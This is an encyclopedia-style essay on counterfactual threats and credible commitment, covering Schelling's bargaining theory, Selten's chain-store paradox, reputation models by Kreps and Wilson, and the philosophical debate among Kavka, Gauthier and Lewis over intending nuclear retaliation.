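# Counterfactual threats and credible commitment to disastrous actions

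## What a threat commits an agent to

An agent can sometimes prevent a harm by being committed to doing something terrible if the harm occurs. A government that would answer an invasion with nuclear weapons may for that reason never be invaded. If the commitment works, the agent never has to perform the terrible act, so it seems not to matter how bad the act is, and nobody learns whether the agent would have gone through with it. But the agent has to be committed to an act that it will apparently have no reason to perform when the time comes. Strategists and game theorists have worked on this problem since the 1950s. Philosophers came to it through puzzles about intention and the morality of nuclear deterrence, and AI researchers through programs that can predict one another's choices.

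Much of the vocabulary comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalled that the central idea came to him as a graduate student. He had read reviews of the founding book of game theory (the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose), but not the book itself. He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he kept seeing examples of the idea.

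### A game with two moves

The simplest game with this problem has an attacker and a defender. The attacker moves first and either attacks or holds back. If it attacks, the defender sees this and either retaliates or does nothing. The payoffs below are invented, and each player prefers higher numbers.

| What happens | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0 |
| Attack, no retaliation | 10 | −100 |
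| Attack, then retaliation | −40 | −500 |

The attacker gains 10 from the attack and loses 50 if the defender retaliates. The defender loses 100 in the attack and another 400 if it retaliates, which recovers none of the 100. That additional 400 is the *execution cost*, the extra harm that the threatener suffers, or cares about, if it carries out the threat. This harm can be the defender's own losses or deaths among strangers that the defender cares about.

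Suppose the defender announces beforehand that it will retaliate. This is a *threat*, a declared or evident disposition to harm another agent if it does, or fails to do, some act, where carrying the threat out would also leave the threatener worse off. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict* (first published in 1960), treated this loss to the threatener as the distinctive part, and preferred the word *warning* where the speaker would want to act anyway. A householder who tells a trespasser that she will call the police is warning him, since she would want to call anyway, whereas telling him that she will shoot is a threat.

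Whether a defender is making a threat or a warning depends on its payoffs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry, payoffs represent everything a player cares about. A defender that valued revenge enough to outweigh the 400 would therefore be issuing a warning, and would pose no puzzle. The hard case is a defender that says it will retaliate even though, all things considered, it gains nothing by doing so.

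A *promise* also binds the speaker to something it may later want to get out of, but the other party usually welcomes the commitment and can hold the speaker to it or release the speaker from it. A promiser bears the burden of acting when the promise has worked, while a threatener bears it when the threat has failed. Many threats need to include a promise. Schelling observed that relentless pursuit will not make spies give themselves up unless those who come forward get immunity. Likewise, the defender's threat will not deter an attacker who expects the same punishment for holding back.

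A *bluff* is a threat made by an agent that knows it is not committed. We cannot always tell from what happened whether a threat was a bluff. Nations have bluffed, but Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, noted that they have also made threats sincerely and then changed their minds when the time came, so an abandoned threat need not have been a bluff. A successful threat is even harder to classify. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) imagined a buyer who would pay up to twenty for something, as the seller knows, but who says he is firmly resolved to pay no more than sixteen. The seller gives in. The buyer may have fooled him, may have told him the truth, or may not have known what he himself would have done if the seller had refused, which the sale leaves untested.

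### Solving the game backwards

Now suppose that nothing binds the defender except its announcement. The standard way to predict what rational players will do is to reason backwards from the last choice. After an attack, the defender gets −100 if it does nothing and −500 if it carries out its threat, so it does nothing. The attacker can foresee this, so it attacks, because attacking yields 10 and holding back yields 0. The announcement doesn't change either choice.

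Game theorists call the result a *subgame-perfect equilibrium*. A *strategy* is a complete plan that gives an action for every point at which the player might have to choose, including points that play never reaches. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing only its own strategy. A *subgame* is the part of a game that remains from some point onwards. A set of strategies is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if it forms a Nash equilibrium in every subgame as well as in the whole game. Every choice in it, including those that play never reaches, is the best available to the player from that point on.

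The definitions matter because the two-move game has two Nash equilibria in which neither player randomises. In one, the attacker attacks and the defender does nothing. In the other, the attacker holds back and the defender's strategy is to retaliate if attacked. The second is a Nash equilibrium because the attacker would drop from 0 to −40 by attacking, and the defender gets 0 whatever it plans to do, since no attack comes. But once an attack has happened, retaliating leaves the defender 400 worse off than doing nothing, so only the first equilibrium is subgame-perfect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Nash equilibrium is insensitive to what happens off the path of play, although what players would do there is often why play never gets there.

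So the peaceful equilibrium survives only if nobody examines a choice that never has to be made in that equilibrium. Reinhard Selten, a German economist, examined such choices in 1965. According to the University of Bonn's page *Prof. em. Dr. Dr. h. c. mult. Reinhard Selten*, he drastically cut the number of Nash equilibria by excluding threats that are not credible. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, traced Schelling's influence on Selten. Game theorists had usually reduced a game that unfolds over time to one simultaneous choice among complete plans, which hides this problem. Selten remarked in 1964 that Schelling had raised important questions about how people bind themselves to threats, and that the prevailing theory had assumed those questions away.

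A threat is *credible* here if its target takes the possibility that it will be carried out seriously enough to change behaviour. In Selten's tradition, a threat lacks credibility if the threatener would have a better option when the time came to carry it out. The two meanings coincide when the target is an attacker that knows all the payoffs and reasons backwards. They differ when the attacker is unsure of the payoffs, or unsure whether the defender still has a choice.

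### The advantage of fewer options

If the defender no longer has the option of doing nothing, retaliation automatically follows an attack. The attacker then gets −40 if it attacks and 0 if it holds back, so it holds back. Losing the option it would have used raises the defender's payoff from −100 to 0.

Schelling's best-known point, made in 1956, is that in bargaining "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In his example, a man wants to buy a house that is worth $20,000 to him. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Any price above $16,000 would now cost him more than $21,000 in total, so he would walk away, and he only needs to show the seller the bet to prove it. Binding himself this way is easier than bluffing convincingly. Schelling himself pointed out that the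 seller can defeat the scheme by paying the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet.

From here on, a *commitment* (or "precommitment") is anything done beforehand that settles, or makes much more likely, what an agent will do if a condition is met. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling sorted the means of commitment by their effect on the later choice. Some remove it, as when a driver goes too fast to stop. Some hand it to another party who will want to carry out the threat, as when a ruler gives the power to punish to sadists. Others leave the choice in place but attach a penalty to backing down. That penalty must exceed the execution cost, which is 400 in the two-move game. A defender that stakes only 300 on its word would still prefer to do nothing after an attack, losing 400 instead of 500, so the attacker attacks and the defender loses its stake. When the threatened act is a catastrophe,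 it is hard to think of a penalty that would exceed it, or of a court that would survive to enforce one. For threats on that scale, the serious candidates are removing the choice, handing it over, and being a different sort of agent.

That last possibility also has a long history. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), which Ellsberg first gave as a lecture in 1959, starts from the problem that a threat is inherently implausible if carrying it out would harm the threatener. It lists four ways around this problem. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably, put up something it would forfeit by backing down, make the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational. In Ellsberg's view, Hitler had the further advantage of actually being irrational. *The Strategy of Conflict* and *The Art of Commitment* similarly observe that dogs, small children and fanatics are hard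 to threaten, and that a reputation for cool self-control does not always help a person or government making threats. An agent that wants the benefits of irrationality while staying rational needs another way to get them.

### What the commitment is worth before and after the fact

In the two-move game the attack was certain unless the defender was bound. Real defenders seldom know that much. Most neighbours have no wish to attack, and some will attack whatever they are told. So let an attack cost the defender A, let its probability be p0 without the commitment and p1 with it, and let retaliation cost a further R. An uncommitted defender does not retaliate, and its expected loss is p0 × A. A committed defender loses A + R whenever an attack comes, an expected loss of p1 × (A + R). Committing pays if the latter is smaller, which rearranges to

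(p0 − p1) × A > p1 × R.

The left side is the harm the commitment can be expected to prevent, and the right side is the expected cost of having to carry out the threat. With A = 100 and p0 = 0.1, the largest execution cost worth risking depends on p1 as follows.

| Probability of attack with the commitment (p1) | R must stay below |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 900 |
| 0.001 | 9,900 |
| 0.0001 | 99,900 |

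At p1 = 0.001, an agent benefits from being committed to an act almost a hundred times as bad as the attack it is meant to prevent. Schelling explained the logic: "The more certain the contingent fulfillment is, the less likely is actual fulfillment." As p1 goes to zero, the limit on R disappears, because the agent never has to carry out the act if no attack comes.

This arithmetic has two problems in practice. The first is that p1 is very hard to know, and an error in it matters more the larger R is. A defender that accepts R = 9,000 because it believes p1 is 0.001 expects to lose 9.1 instead of 10. If the true figure is 0.01, it expects to lose 91. It also isn't sensible to set p1 at zero. Schelling, who allowed for a fixed probability that a threat fails, listed ordinary reasons for failure: the threatener has misjudged what the other side wants, the message did not get through, or the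 other side had already bound itself to attack or lost the power to comply.

A committed defender may also retaliate when there has been no attack. Schelling compared this to a watchdog that bites passersby. If it happens with probability e, the commitment adds roughly e × R to the expected harm, so R still has a limit even when p1 is zero. With e at one in a thousand and the other numbers unchanged, R has to stay below 10,000 even if the threat deters every attack. An untested threat is therefore harmless only if the commitment never misfires.

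This calculation applies *before the fact*, when the agent is choosing a *policy*, a rule for what it does in every situation it might face, including those it never reaches. *After the fact*, once the condition of the threat has been met, the defender has lost A whatever it does next, and it loses R as well only if it retaliates. Neither p0 nor p1 affects this choice, so it makes no difference how good the policy looked when the agent adopted it. Myerson makes the general point that if a threat is valuable only because it influences another player's action, there is no general reason to expect the threatener to want to carry it out once that player has acted. Schelling described a stage between the failure of a threat and its execution in which both sides have an interest in undoing the commitment, though they may be unable to agree how. He concluded that a threat should leave as little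 room as possible for judgement, because any loophole the target can see beforehand gives it a reason not to believe the threat.

The two results are consistent because one ranks policies and the other ranks acts, and the best policy can include an act that is not the best one when the time comes to perform it. People disagree about which ranking a rational agent should follow at that point. One side argues that an agent that would switch to ranking acts could not have had the policy in the first place, unless something outside the agent bound it to the policy. The other side replies that this only shows what kind of agent it would have been good to be, and that the defender still has to decide what to do once the damage is done.

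### What the target has to believe

The attacker has a calculation of its own. Let it gain g by attacking and lose h when punished, and let q be the probability it gives to punishment. Attacking is worth g − q × h to it, so it holds back when

q > g / h.

The larger the punishment, the less likely retaliation has to seem for the threat to deter an attacker. In the two-move game, where g is 10 and h is 50, the attacker has to put the chance of retaliation above one in five. If h is 1,000, the threshold falls to one in a hundred. If h is 100,000, it falls to one in ten thousand, a chance that even a sceptic might grant.

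This condition does not depend on the defender's losses, and Schelling used that to argue that a threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt the threatener more than the target. He was answering a common intuition, held by the game theorists Luce and Raiffa, that a plausible threat is one that "will hurt you more than it hurts me". In his example, a man who threatens to blow his brains out all over your new suit unless you hand over the last slice of toast will get the toast if you know that he has arranged to have to do it. The outcome depends on whether the target believes in the arrangement. Schelling granted the intuition some truth once error is possible, since a threatener with more to lose from a failed threat may do better not to make one.

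If the attacker thinks the defender still has a choice, q falls as R rises, because the more the defender would lose by retaliating, the less likely retaliation looks. R often grows along with h, since the weapons that do most damage to the other side also do most damage to everybody else. Schelling held that no threat is too large to be an effective deterrent unless its size makes it hard to believe, as with a threat of atomic destruction for small misdemeanours. That exception covers many cases. If the attacker is sure that the defender can back out, increasing h doesn't help, because q is close to zero. If it thinks there is even a small chance that the defender cannot back out, a large enough h will deter it. Evidence that the defender is bound to retaliate therefore strengthens the threat more than any demonstration of what retaliation would be like.

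Read together, the two conditions also tell a threatener when to be moderate. It needs q above g/h and gains nothing from going further, while every reduction in expected execution cost makes the commitment cheaper to hold. Schelling's solution was to commit to a lottery. The defender in the two-move game could bind itself to retaliate with probability 0.21, just over the one in five that the attacker needs to see. Its expected execution cost falls from 400 to 84. If p0 is 0.1, the commitment now pays as long as it brings the chance of attack below about 5.4 per cent, where the certain threat would have had to bring it below 2. (Threats whose execution is partly out of the threatener's hands are a further development of the idea.)

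### Three questions for each case

Whether an agent can be committed to a disastrous act depends partly on what mechanism would hold it to the act when both sides want it released. Whether carrying out the threat would be rational is a separate question, and the two can have different answers. A machine that fires automatically will carry out the threat whether or not anyone should want it to. Conversely, an agent may be convinced that it ought to retaliate but find that it cannot.

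When a threat deters every attack, no one observes whether the defender would have carried it out. Suppose a defender faces a 0.1 chance of attack each year without a commitment and a 0.001 chance with one that works. The probability of ten years without an attack is about 0.35 in the first case and 0.99 in the second, so ten such years are some evidence that something is deterring the attacker. They are no evidence about whether the defender would retaliate, because a bluff that the attacker believes would make them just as likely.

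Small-scale threats can get round this because they sometimes fail, and carrying them out then builds a record. Schelling reprinted a nineteenth-century account of the Bhats and Charans, bards of western India who carried bullion through country where a strong escort would not have protected it. A bard who met robbers threatened to gash his own limbs and, if that did not move them, to kill himself or his child. By that account, the bards never hesitated to sacrifice their lives, and the fear of bearing the guilt for their deaths was usually enough to deter robbers. A threat has no such record if it can be carried out only once and doing so would destroy everything it was meant to protect. Its credibility has to come instead from the machinery, from the agent's character or reasoning, or, if the agent is a program, from its code.

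## The chain store: threats at points never reached

A defender that faces many attackers has a reason to retaliate that the defender in the two-move game lacked, because punishing the first attacker might deter the rest. Selten (1974) examined this idea in *The Chain Store Paradox*, a working paper published in a journal in 1978. He imagined a company with a branch in each of 20 towns, where one local rival has enough money to open a competing shop. The rivals decide in turn whether to enter, and everyone sees what happened in the earlier towns. If a rival enters, the store can share the market or fight a price war that hurts them both.

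| What happens in a town | Rival | Store |
|---|---|---|
| Rival stays out | 1 | 5 |
| Rival enters, store yields | 2 | 2 |
| Rival enters, store fights | 0 | 0 |

Fighting a rival costs the store 2 in that town, and each rival that stays out earns it an extra 3. So threatening to fight every entrant looks profitable if every three fights deter more than two rivals.

The game can be solved backwards from town 20. If the last rival enters, the store yields, because 2 is better than 0 and there is no later rival to deter. The last rival foresees this and enters. In town 19, the store could gain from fighting only by deterring the last rival, who will enter anyway. So the store yields in town 19 too, and the rival there enters. The same argument applies to town 18 and every town before it. All 20 rivals enter, the store never fights, and it earns 40.

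Selten accepted this proof but did not believe that people would play this way, and he wrote that in the store's position he would try deterrence himself. He would fight any rival that entered in the first 17 towns and yield in the last three. If the threat deters all 17 rivals, the store earns 91. Even if it has to fight ten of them before the other seven are deterred, it earns 41. The plan has no principled stopping point, since a store that is sure to yield in the last three towns has no reason to fight in town 17 either. But that argument would probably not reassure the rival in town 2. Selten called the conflict between plausible behaviour and the theory a "disturbing disagreement" and attributed it to limits on human rationality. In his account, people decide at several levels of reasoning, so someone can follow the proof, agree with it and still not act on it.

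### What the store "would" do

The proof may also be flawed. It relies on claims about what the store would do in towns 2 to 20 after any history, including those in which it has already fought, yet it concludes that the store never fights. In *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited*, Trockel (1986) asked what a rival should think in one of those histories. Suppose the first seven rivals trust the proof and enter, and the store fights all seven. The eighth rival can keep trusting the proof and enter, or it can stay out. If it and the next eight rivals stay out, the store earns 45 from those nine towns alone, more than the 40 it would have earned by yielding in all 20. The seven fights therefore need not have been irrational.

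The sentence "if the store had fought seven times, it would yield the eighth time" has two readings. In the first, we keep all our beliefs about the store, suppose that seven fights somehow happened, and work out its best move from there, which is to yield. In the second, we treat the fights as evidence about the store, so we may have to give up some of those beliefs, and it is no longer clear what the store will do. Backward reasoning requires the first reading. If rivals revise their beliefs after a fight, then a fight in town 7 can affect town 8, which the proof assumes cannot happen.

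### Small errors

Selten's own answer, published in 1975, was to suppose that every player occasionally makes mistakes, as if its hand trembled when it reached for a move. At each choice, every available move has at least a tiny probability of happening by accident, and accidents at different points are independent. Every point in the game then has some chance of being reached, so a player's plan for each point can affect its payoff. An equilibrium is *trembling-hand perfect* if it is the limit of equilibria in such error-prone games as the probabilities of error shrink to zero.

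In the two-move game, suppose an attacker who intends not to attack does so by mistake once in a thousand times. Retaliating lowers the defender's payoff by 400, so planning to retaliate gives the defender an average payoff 0.4 lower than planning to do nothing. If the mistake happens once in a million times, the loss is smaller but not zero. The equilibrium in which an empty threat prevents an attack therefore fails the test however rare the mistakes are.

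This test also rules out some threats that pass the older one. Trockel proposed a version of the chain store game in which the store settles its response in each town before it learns whether the rival has entered. He argued that the order makes no difference, because the response only matters if the rival does enter. But in this version the store never has to decide whether to fight a rival it knows has entered. If it is sure that the rival will stay out, planning to fight does it no harm, and Trockel showed that the threat can then survive in an equilibrium where every choice is best given the chooser's beliefs. He conceded that the threat is no more plausible in a single town, and relied on repetition to make it convincing. But if rivals sometimes enter by mistake, planning to fight in a single town is worse for the store than planning to yield. Trockel's change of order matters because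 the store chooses a policy and never reconsiders the act, which is close to having a commitment.

Trembles are less convincing as an account of what the eighth rival should believe. On this account, the seven fights were unrelated accidents and are no evidence of what the store will do in the eighth town. If an accident has a probability of one in a thousand, seven in a row have a probability of one in 10²¹. Suppose the eighth rival had begun with a one-in-a-billion suspicion that this store likes price wars and always fights. After seven fights, that explanation would be about a trillion times as likely as the accidents. Only a rival that had almost completely ruled out such explanations from the start could still expect the store to yield.

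### Aumann and Stalnaker on surprising moves

The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995) that if the players' rationality is common knowledge, in a game where everyone sees every earlier move, play follows the path that backward reasoning predicts. Something is *common knowledge* if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Rationality here covers what players would do at every point in the game, including points that play never reaches.

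The philosopher Robert Stalnaker disputed that last condition. In *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games* (1996), he began by observing that anyone deciding what to do has to think about situations they know will never come about. A player also has to consider how their possible moves would change what the others believe. Even if I know that you are rational, I might stop believing it if you did something only an irrational person would do.

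In a small game, Ann can stop, which gives both players 2, or pass the move to Bob. Bob can stop, which gives them both 1, or pass the move back. Ann can then stop, which gives them both 0, or continue, which gives them both 3. Working backwards, we find that Ann would continue at the end, so Bob would pass, so Ann should pass at the start, and they get 3 each. But suppose that Bob expects Ann to stop at the start, and that if she passed he would conclude that she makes bad choices and might well take the 0. He would then stop. Ann knows this, so his plan deters her from passing as a threat would, though he doesn't mean it as one. She stops at once, and they get 2 each. Neither has chosen badly given what they believe, and because Ann never passes, Bob's opinion of her is never tested.

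A defender of Aumann can reply that Bob knows Ann is rational at every point, so he cannot expect her to take 0 when she could have 3. A defender of Stalnaker can answer that Bob knows this at the start, but the question is what he would believe after a move he was certain she would not make. The theorem is sound, and the disagreement is about whether its assumption should govern beliefs after a surprise. The economist Ken Binmore had argued since 1987 that rational players need not keep reasoning backwards once someone has left the predicted path, and his *Rationality and Backward Induction* defended that view against Aumann's theorem.

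Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, showed that some games need only a weaker assumption. In the centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to end the game or let it continue, and backward reasoning implies that the first player will end it immediately. Aumann proved that this happens if it is common knowledge at the start that the players will choose rationally at the points they actually reach. This result depends less on imaginary situations, but it still concerns what the players know before anyone has done anything surprising.

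Backward reasoning in the chain-store game requires rivals who expect the store to choose rationally from now on, whatever it has done so far. Such a rival can watch 19 price wars and still enter the twentieth town without worrying. Stalnaker's position seems to better describe anyone who learns from experience, but it does not establish that fighting would work, because it leaves open what rivals would conclude from a fight. Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, proposed that each player assign probabilities to everyone's later choices and act on them. This permits deterrence, but players need some basis for the probabilities.

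### A small chance that the store likes fighting

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, derived those probabilities from the rivals' uncertainty about the store's payoffs. With probability p the store is *tough*, meaning that it does better in each town by fighting an entrant than by yielding. Otherwise it is *weak* and has payoffs like those in Selten's table. The store knows which type it is, but the rivals know only p, which they revise as they watch the store. A rival gets 0 if it stays out, b if it enters and the store yields, and b − 1 if it enters and the store fights, where b is between 0 and 1. Selten's payoffs for the rivals, rescaled, give b = 0.5.

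In the last town a weak store yields, so the rival stays out only if p is greater than b. With two towns left, a weak store has a reason to imitate a tough one. It can't do so every time, because a fight would then tell the last rival nothing and would not keep it out. It can't always yield either, because a fight would then prove that the store was tough, and a weak store would want to take advantage of that. So, when p is below b, the weak store fights just often enough that a fight raises the last rival's estimate of toughness to exactly b. For that to happen, the total probability of a fight has to be p/b. The rival in the second-to-last town stays out if this is greater than b, which means that p has to be greater than b². Each additional town multiplies the threshold by b again, so with n towns left, counting the current one, a rival stays out if

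p > bⁿ.

The threshold falls very quickly. With b = 0.5 and a probability of toughness of only 0.01, the rivals behave as follows.

| Towns left | Threshold bⁿ | What the rival does |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.000001 | Stays out |
| 10 | 0.001 | Stays out |
| 7 | 0.008 | Stays out |
| 6 | 0.016 | Enters |

The first 14 of the 20 rivals stay out. If one of them entered town 1 by mistake, even a weak store would fight. With Selten's payoffs, yielding would gain it 2 in that town but show that it was weak, and it would then lose 3 in each of the next 13 towns. A weak store expects to earn 82 over the whole game, compared with 40 in the original version. Although the rivals are 99 per cent sure that the store would rather not fight, they are sure that it would fight in nearly all of those 14 towns.

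Nobody tests the threat in the first 14 towns. Kreps and Wilson note that rivals learn nothing about the store when nobody enters, so after 14 quiet towns they still put the probability that the store is tough at 0.01. The store's reputation involves no past behaviour, unlike reputation in the usual sense. The fifteenth rival has no more evidence about the store than the first had, and it enters because fewer towns are left.

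Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, independently reached the same main result, that a company can rationally fight early entrants at a loss because doing so deters others. In their model, as Trockel describes it, the unusual store can only fight. A small chance that the store is bound by a commitment can therefore have the same effect as a small chance that it enjoys fighting, and a store that is not bound gains by acting as if it were. Kreps and Wilson add that deterrence can work even when every rival knows the store is weak, as long as each is unsure that the others know it.

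These models do not remove the problem of surprising moves. Both kinds of store would fight in most of the early towns, so yielding there has zero probability in the model, and the usual rule for updating beliefs would not apply if it happened. Kreps and Wilson assume that rivals who saw the store yield would be certain that it is weak. They admit that this assumption is somewhat arbitrary, although some others would not sustain the threat. They also suspect that a theorist could get almost any prediction out of such a game by choosing the initial doubt cleverly, and they say that game theory does not help with that choice.

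Experiments offer limited support for the theory. Wilson's *Deterrence in Oligopolistic Competition* (1987), written for a workshop on preventing nuclear war, cites a laboratory study by Isaac and Smith that found no predatory pricing in conditions where the theory gives reason to expect it. Wilson also doubts that positive findings about markets carry over to politics.

### The last town

Reputation effects grow with the number of encounters still to come. Fighting can be worth the cost to a weak store while it has later towns to protect, but in the last town it has none, so it yields regardless of its record. Suppose that rivals enter each of towns 15 to 19 and the store fights all five. The estimated probability that it is tough rises from 0.01 to 0.5. So half of the stores with that record are weak, and all of those will yield in town 20.

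Deterrence depends on how much the store values the remaining towns as well as on how many there are. Kreps and Wilson show that if the store discounts the future heavily enough, a weak store yields to the first entrant and rivals stay out only if p is greater than b, as in a game with a single town. With Selten's payoffs, this happens when each town is worth less than 0.4 times as much to the store as the one before it.

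A threat is always in this position if carrying it out would destroy everything the threatener might protect later. Carrying it out cannot deter a future attacker, so an agent that would rather back down has no reason to imitate one that would not. A government deciding whether to answer an all-out nuclear attack, for example, has no later attacks to deter. In such cases, the target's estimate of the chance of punishment is just its estimate of the chance that the agent really is tough or bound. Even a small chance can be enough to deter if the punishment is very severe, as in the two-move game, but the prospect of later rounds no longer turns a 1 per cent chance of toughness into near-certain retaliation.

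## Nuclear retaliation after deterrence has failed

In the 1970s and 1980s, when the United States and the Soviet Union each threatened to answer an all-out nuclear attack in kind, philosophers examined the position of a government whose threat had failed to prevent an attack. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, asked what a government ought to intend before any attack. He imagined a nation whose only reliable way to prevent a nuclear attack is to threaten retaliation. The threat will work if the nation intends to retaliate, but if it is bluffing, its rival will probably find out through leaks or spies. In this case, retaliating after a surprise attack had destroyed the nation would be wrong. It would punish the leaders responsible and stop them dominating the post-war world, but it would kill many millions of innocent people, set back the world's recovery and perhaps add enough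 fallout to end the human race.

Kavka called this a *Special Deterrent Situation*. An agent is in one if it reasonably and correctly believes four things:

1. To prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offence, it probably has to intend to harm innocent people if the offence occurs.
2. That intention would very probably prevent the offence.
3. The offence and the retaliation would both do very great harm, and the retaliation would do about as much as the offence, or less.
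4. If the offence occurred, the agent would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

The first condition excludes cases where a bluff would be enough. Kavka admitted that few real situations meet it, because bluffing is usually promising. Bluffing is less promising if the defender lies badly, if the defender is a group that decides collectively, or if the attacker is shrewd and knows the defender well. Strategists often claimed that nuclear deterrence needed a real intention to retaliate. If they were right, the superpowers may have been in a situation that met the condition.

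The middle two conditions ensure that the intention lowers the expected harm. In the earlier inequality for when a commitment is worthwhile, let A and R now stand for the harm that the attack and the retaliation do to everyone. If A = R, the inequality reduces to p1 < p0/2, so the intention lowers the expected harm as long as it more than halves the chance of an attack.

Kavka also needed the moral premise that an agent should do whatever has the best expected consequences when a very great deal of harm is at stake. He limited it to cases where people would otherwise probably suffer serious injustice, and where the agent runs at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil. He added the second limit for *absolutists*, who think that some acts, such as deliberately killing innocent people, are wrong whatever the consequences. Forming the intention to retaliate kills nobody and makes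 killing unlikely, so an absolutist can accept the premise unless the prohibition also covers intentions and risks.

### The good agent's predicament

Given this premise, the agent should form the intention to retaliate even though retaliating would be wrong. This contradicts the principle that it is wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong, which Kavka called the *Wrongful Intentions Principle*. The principle seems obvious, even for conditional intentions. Someone who resolves to kill his neighbour at the next insult seems nearly as bad as a murderer, even if the neighbour never insults him again.

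Kavka argued that deterrent intentions are exceptions to the principle that an intention should be judged by the intended act. People usually intend to do something because they want to do it or want its results, so judging the intention by the act makes sense. A deterrer forms the intention to prevent the occasion for retaliation from ever arising, and may have no wish to retaliate. The intention also changes what the rival does, whether or not the deterrer ever retaliates, and the principle does not account for that effect.

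But Kavka argued that a rational and morally good agent cannot form this intention, because it knows that it would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate. An agent that does not treat those reasons as decisive is not good, and one that does but is still disposed to retaliate is not rational. The agent could pledge to retaliate, but that would only be an attempt to form the intention. Even if the pledge produced the disposition to retaliate, Kavka would not count that as a rational intention, because a rational intention has to come from the agent's view of the reasons for the act.

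An agent that wants revenge at any cost has no such difficulty, so it can do the right thing here when a good agent cannot. Kavka described the good agent as "a captive in the prison of his own virtue". The good agent's inability to do the right thing contradicts the *Right-Good Principle* that an act is right if and only if a morally good person would do it in the same situation.

The agent can escape this dilemma by becoming less virtuous. Schelling had suggested delegating retaliation to someone who would want to carry it out, and Kavka pointed out that this could be the agent's own future self. Nobody can become vengeful just by deciding to, but an agent could start a programme of re-education, or some other process, in the hope that it will change the agent's values. Kavka compared this to a lazy but ambitious student who enrols at a fine college hoping to pick up the other students'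 habits. If nothing else will prevent the attack, the agent ought to try to change its values in this way. This conclusion contradicts the *Virtue Preservation Principle*, that it is wrong to deliberately make oneself less virtuous.

The philosopher Thomas Nagel had argued that the idea of justifiably sacrificing one's moral integrity is incoherent, since anyone who does what is justified keeps their integrity. Kavka answered that people can also lose virtue by starting, for good reasons, a process that later makes them worse. A more practical objection is that a good agent would probably fail to corrupt itself and should bluff instead. Kavka replied that the agent can bluff while it tries to corrupt itself, and that if the attack would be terrible enough, even a small chance of success justifies the attempt. The objection also does not apply to an agent that is already vengeful, and it would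 be wrong for such an agent to reform.

Strict utilitarians can accept all these conclusions because they judge acts only by their consequences. A strict Kantian, who cares only about character and the will, can reject them along with the premise about consequences. Kavka thought both views were too one-sided to capture what most people believe about morality, and he found no entirely satisfactory solution.

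### Gauthier's step from intention to act

Much of the debate that followed concerns three claims that cannot all be true:

- It is right to form the intention to retaliate when that is the best way to prevent an attack.
- It would be wrong to retaliate once the attack has happened.
- It is right to form an intention only if it would be right to carry it out.

Kavka rejects the last claim, while the philosopher David Gauthier rejects the second in *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984). Kavka was writing mostly about morality, and Gauthier about rationality, the effective pursuit of one's aims. The two questions coincide if the agent's aims are morally good and so urgent that it would be wrong to pursue them ineffectively.

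As MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, reconstructs it, Gauthier's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An action is rational if it best serves the agent's aims.
2. For a defender that wants as little harm as possible, adopting the intention to retaliate best serves its aims.
3. So it is rational to adopt the intention.
4. Nobody can rationally intend an irrational act.
5. So it is rational to retaliate if deterrence fails.

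In this form the argument looks like wishful thinking, because it infers that retaliation is rational from the fact that this would be useful if true. The argument also works equally well in reverse. Retaliating after an attack serves none of the defender's aims and is therefore irrational, so by step 4 the defender cannot rationally intend it.

Gauthier answered that rationality should apply first to dispositions. An agent that always chooses the act that is best at the time will never retaliate, and everyone can see that, so its threats deter nobody. An agent that first chooses the best disposition to have, and then acts on it, would choose to be disposed to retaliate, and its threats would work. Since the second agent better achieves its own aims, Gauthier concluded that it is the rational one, and that an act is rational if it expresses a disposition that it was rational to adopt. MacIntosh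 calls this last claim the *Inheritance Principle*, because the act inherits its rationality from the disposition.

The defender in Gauthier's argument would accept that retaliating adds to its losses. It counted those losses, weighted by the chance that deterrence would fail, when it adopted the disposition to retaliate, and still judged the disposition worthwhile. Dworkin (1985) made a related point in *Nuclear Intentions* but rejected Gauthier's conclusion. A defender can reasonably change its mind if it finds that it misjudged the original gamble, but the failure of the threat does not show that it did, because failure was always possible.

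### Lewis on two acts and one person

Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, agreed with Kavka that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. Gauthier had charged that anyone who accepts a deterrent policy cannot consistently reject the actions it requires. Lewis replied that the two judgements are consistent, because one concerns forming an intention now and the other concerns launching missiles later. He argued that the agent should form the intention because it may prevent an attack, but should not retaliate if the attack comes, because retaliating can only add to the harm. This holds even if the earlier decision was right and now makes retaliation likely. Lewis therefore accepts Gauthier's argument up to step 3 but rejects the inference from the intention to the act.

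Lewis also considered a reply Gauthier could make. An intention seems to consist partly of a desire, so to give yourself the intention to retaliate, you would have to give yourself a desire that retaliating would satisfy. Retaliating would then be rational after all. Lewis answered that if the new desire conflicts with your other desires, acting on it satisfies that one desire without serving your desires as a whole.

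Judging the two acts separately doesn't settle how to judge the person who performs both. Lewis considered the American officers in the missile fields and submarines, supposing for the sake of argument that they were in Kavka's situation. They protected their country in the best way possible by forming the intention to retaliate, but they were also ready to massacre people who had no say in their government's decisions, when this would achieve only vengeance. Lewis could sympathise with some vengefulness, which he thought inseparable from loving one's country, but not with vengeance that fell mostly on the enemy's own victims. Such an officer would be "benefactor and fiend in one", and Lewis saw no need for an overall verdict except at a last judgement, which has to send the whole person to heaven or hell.

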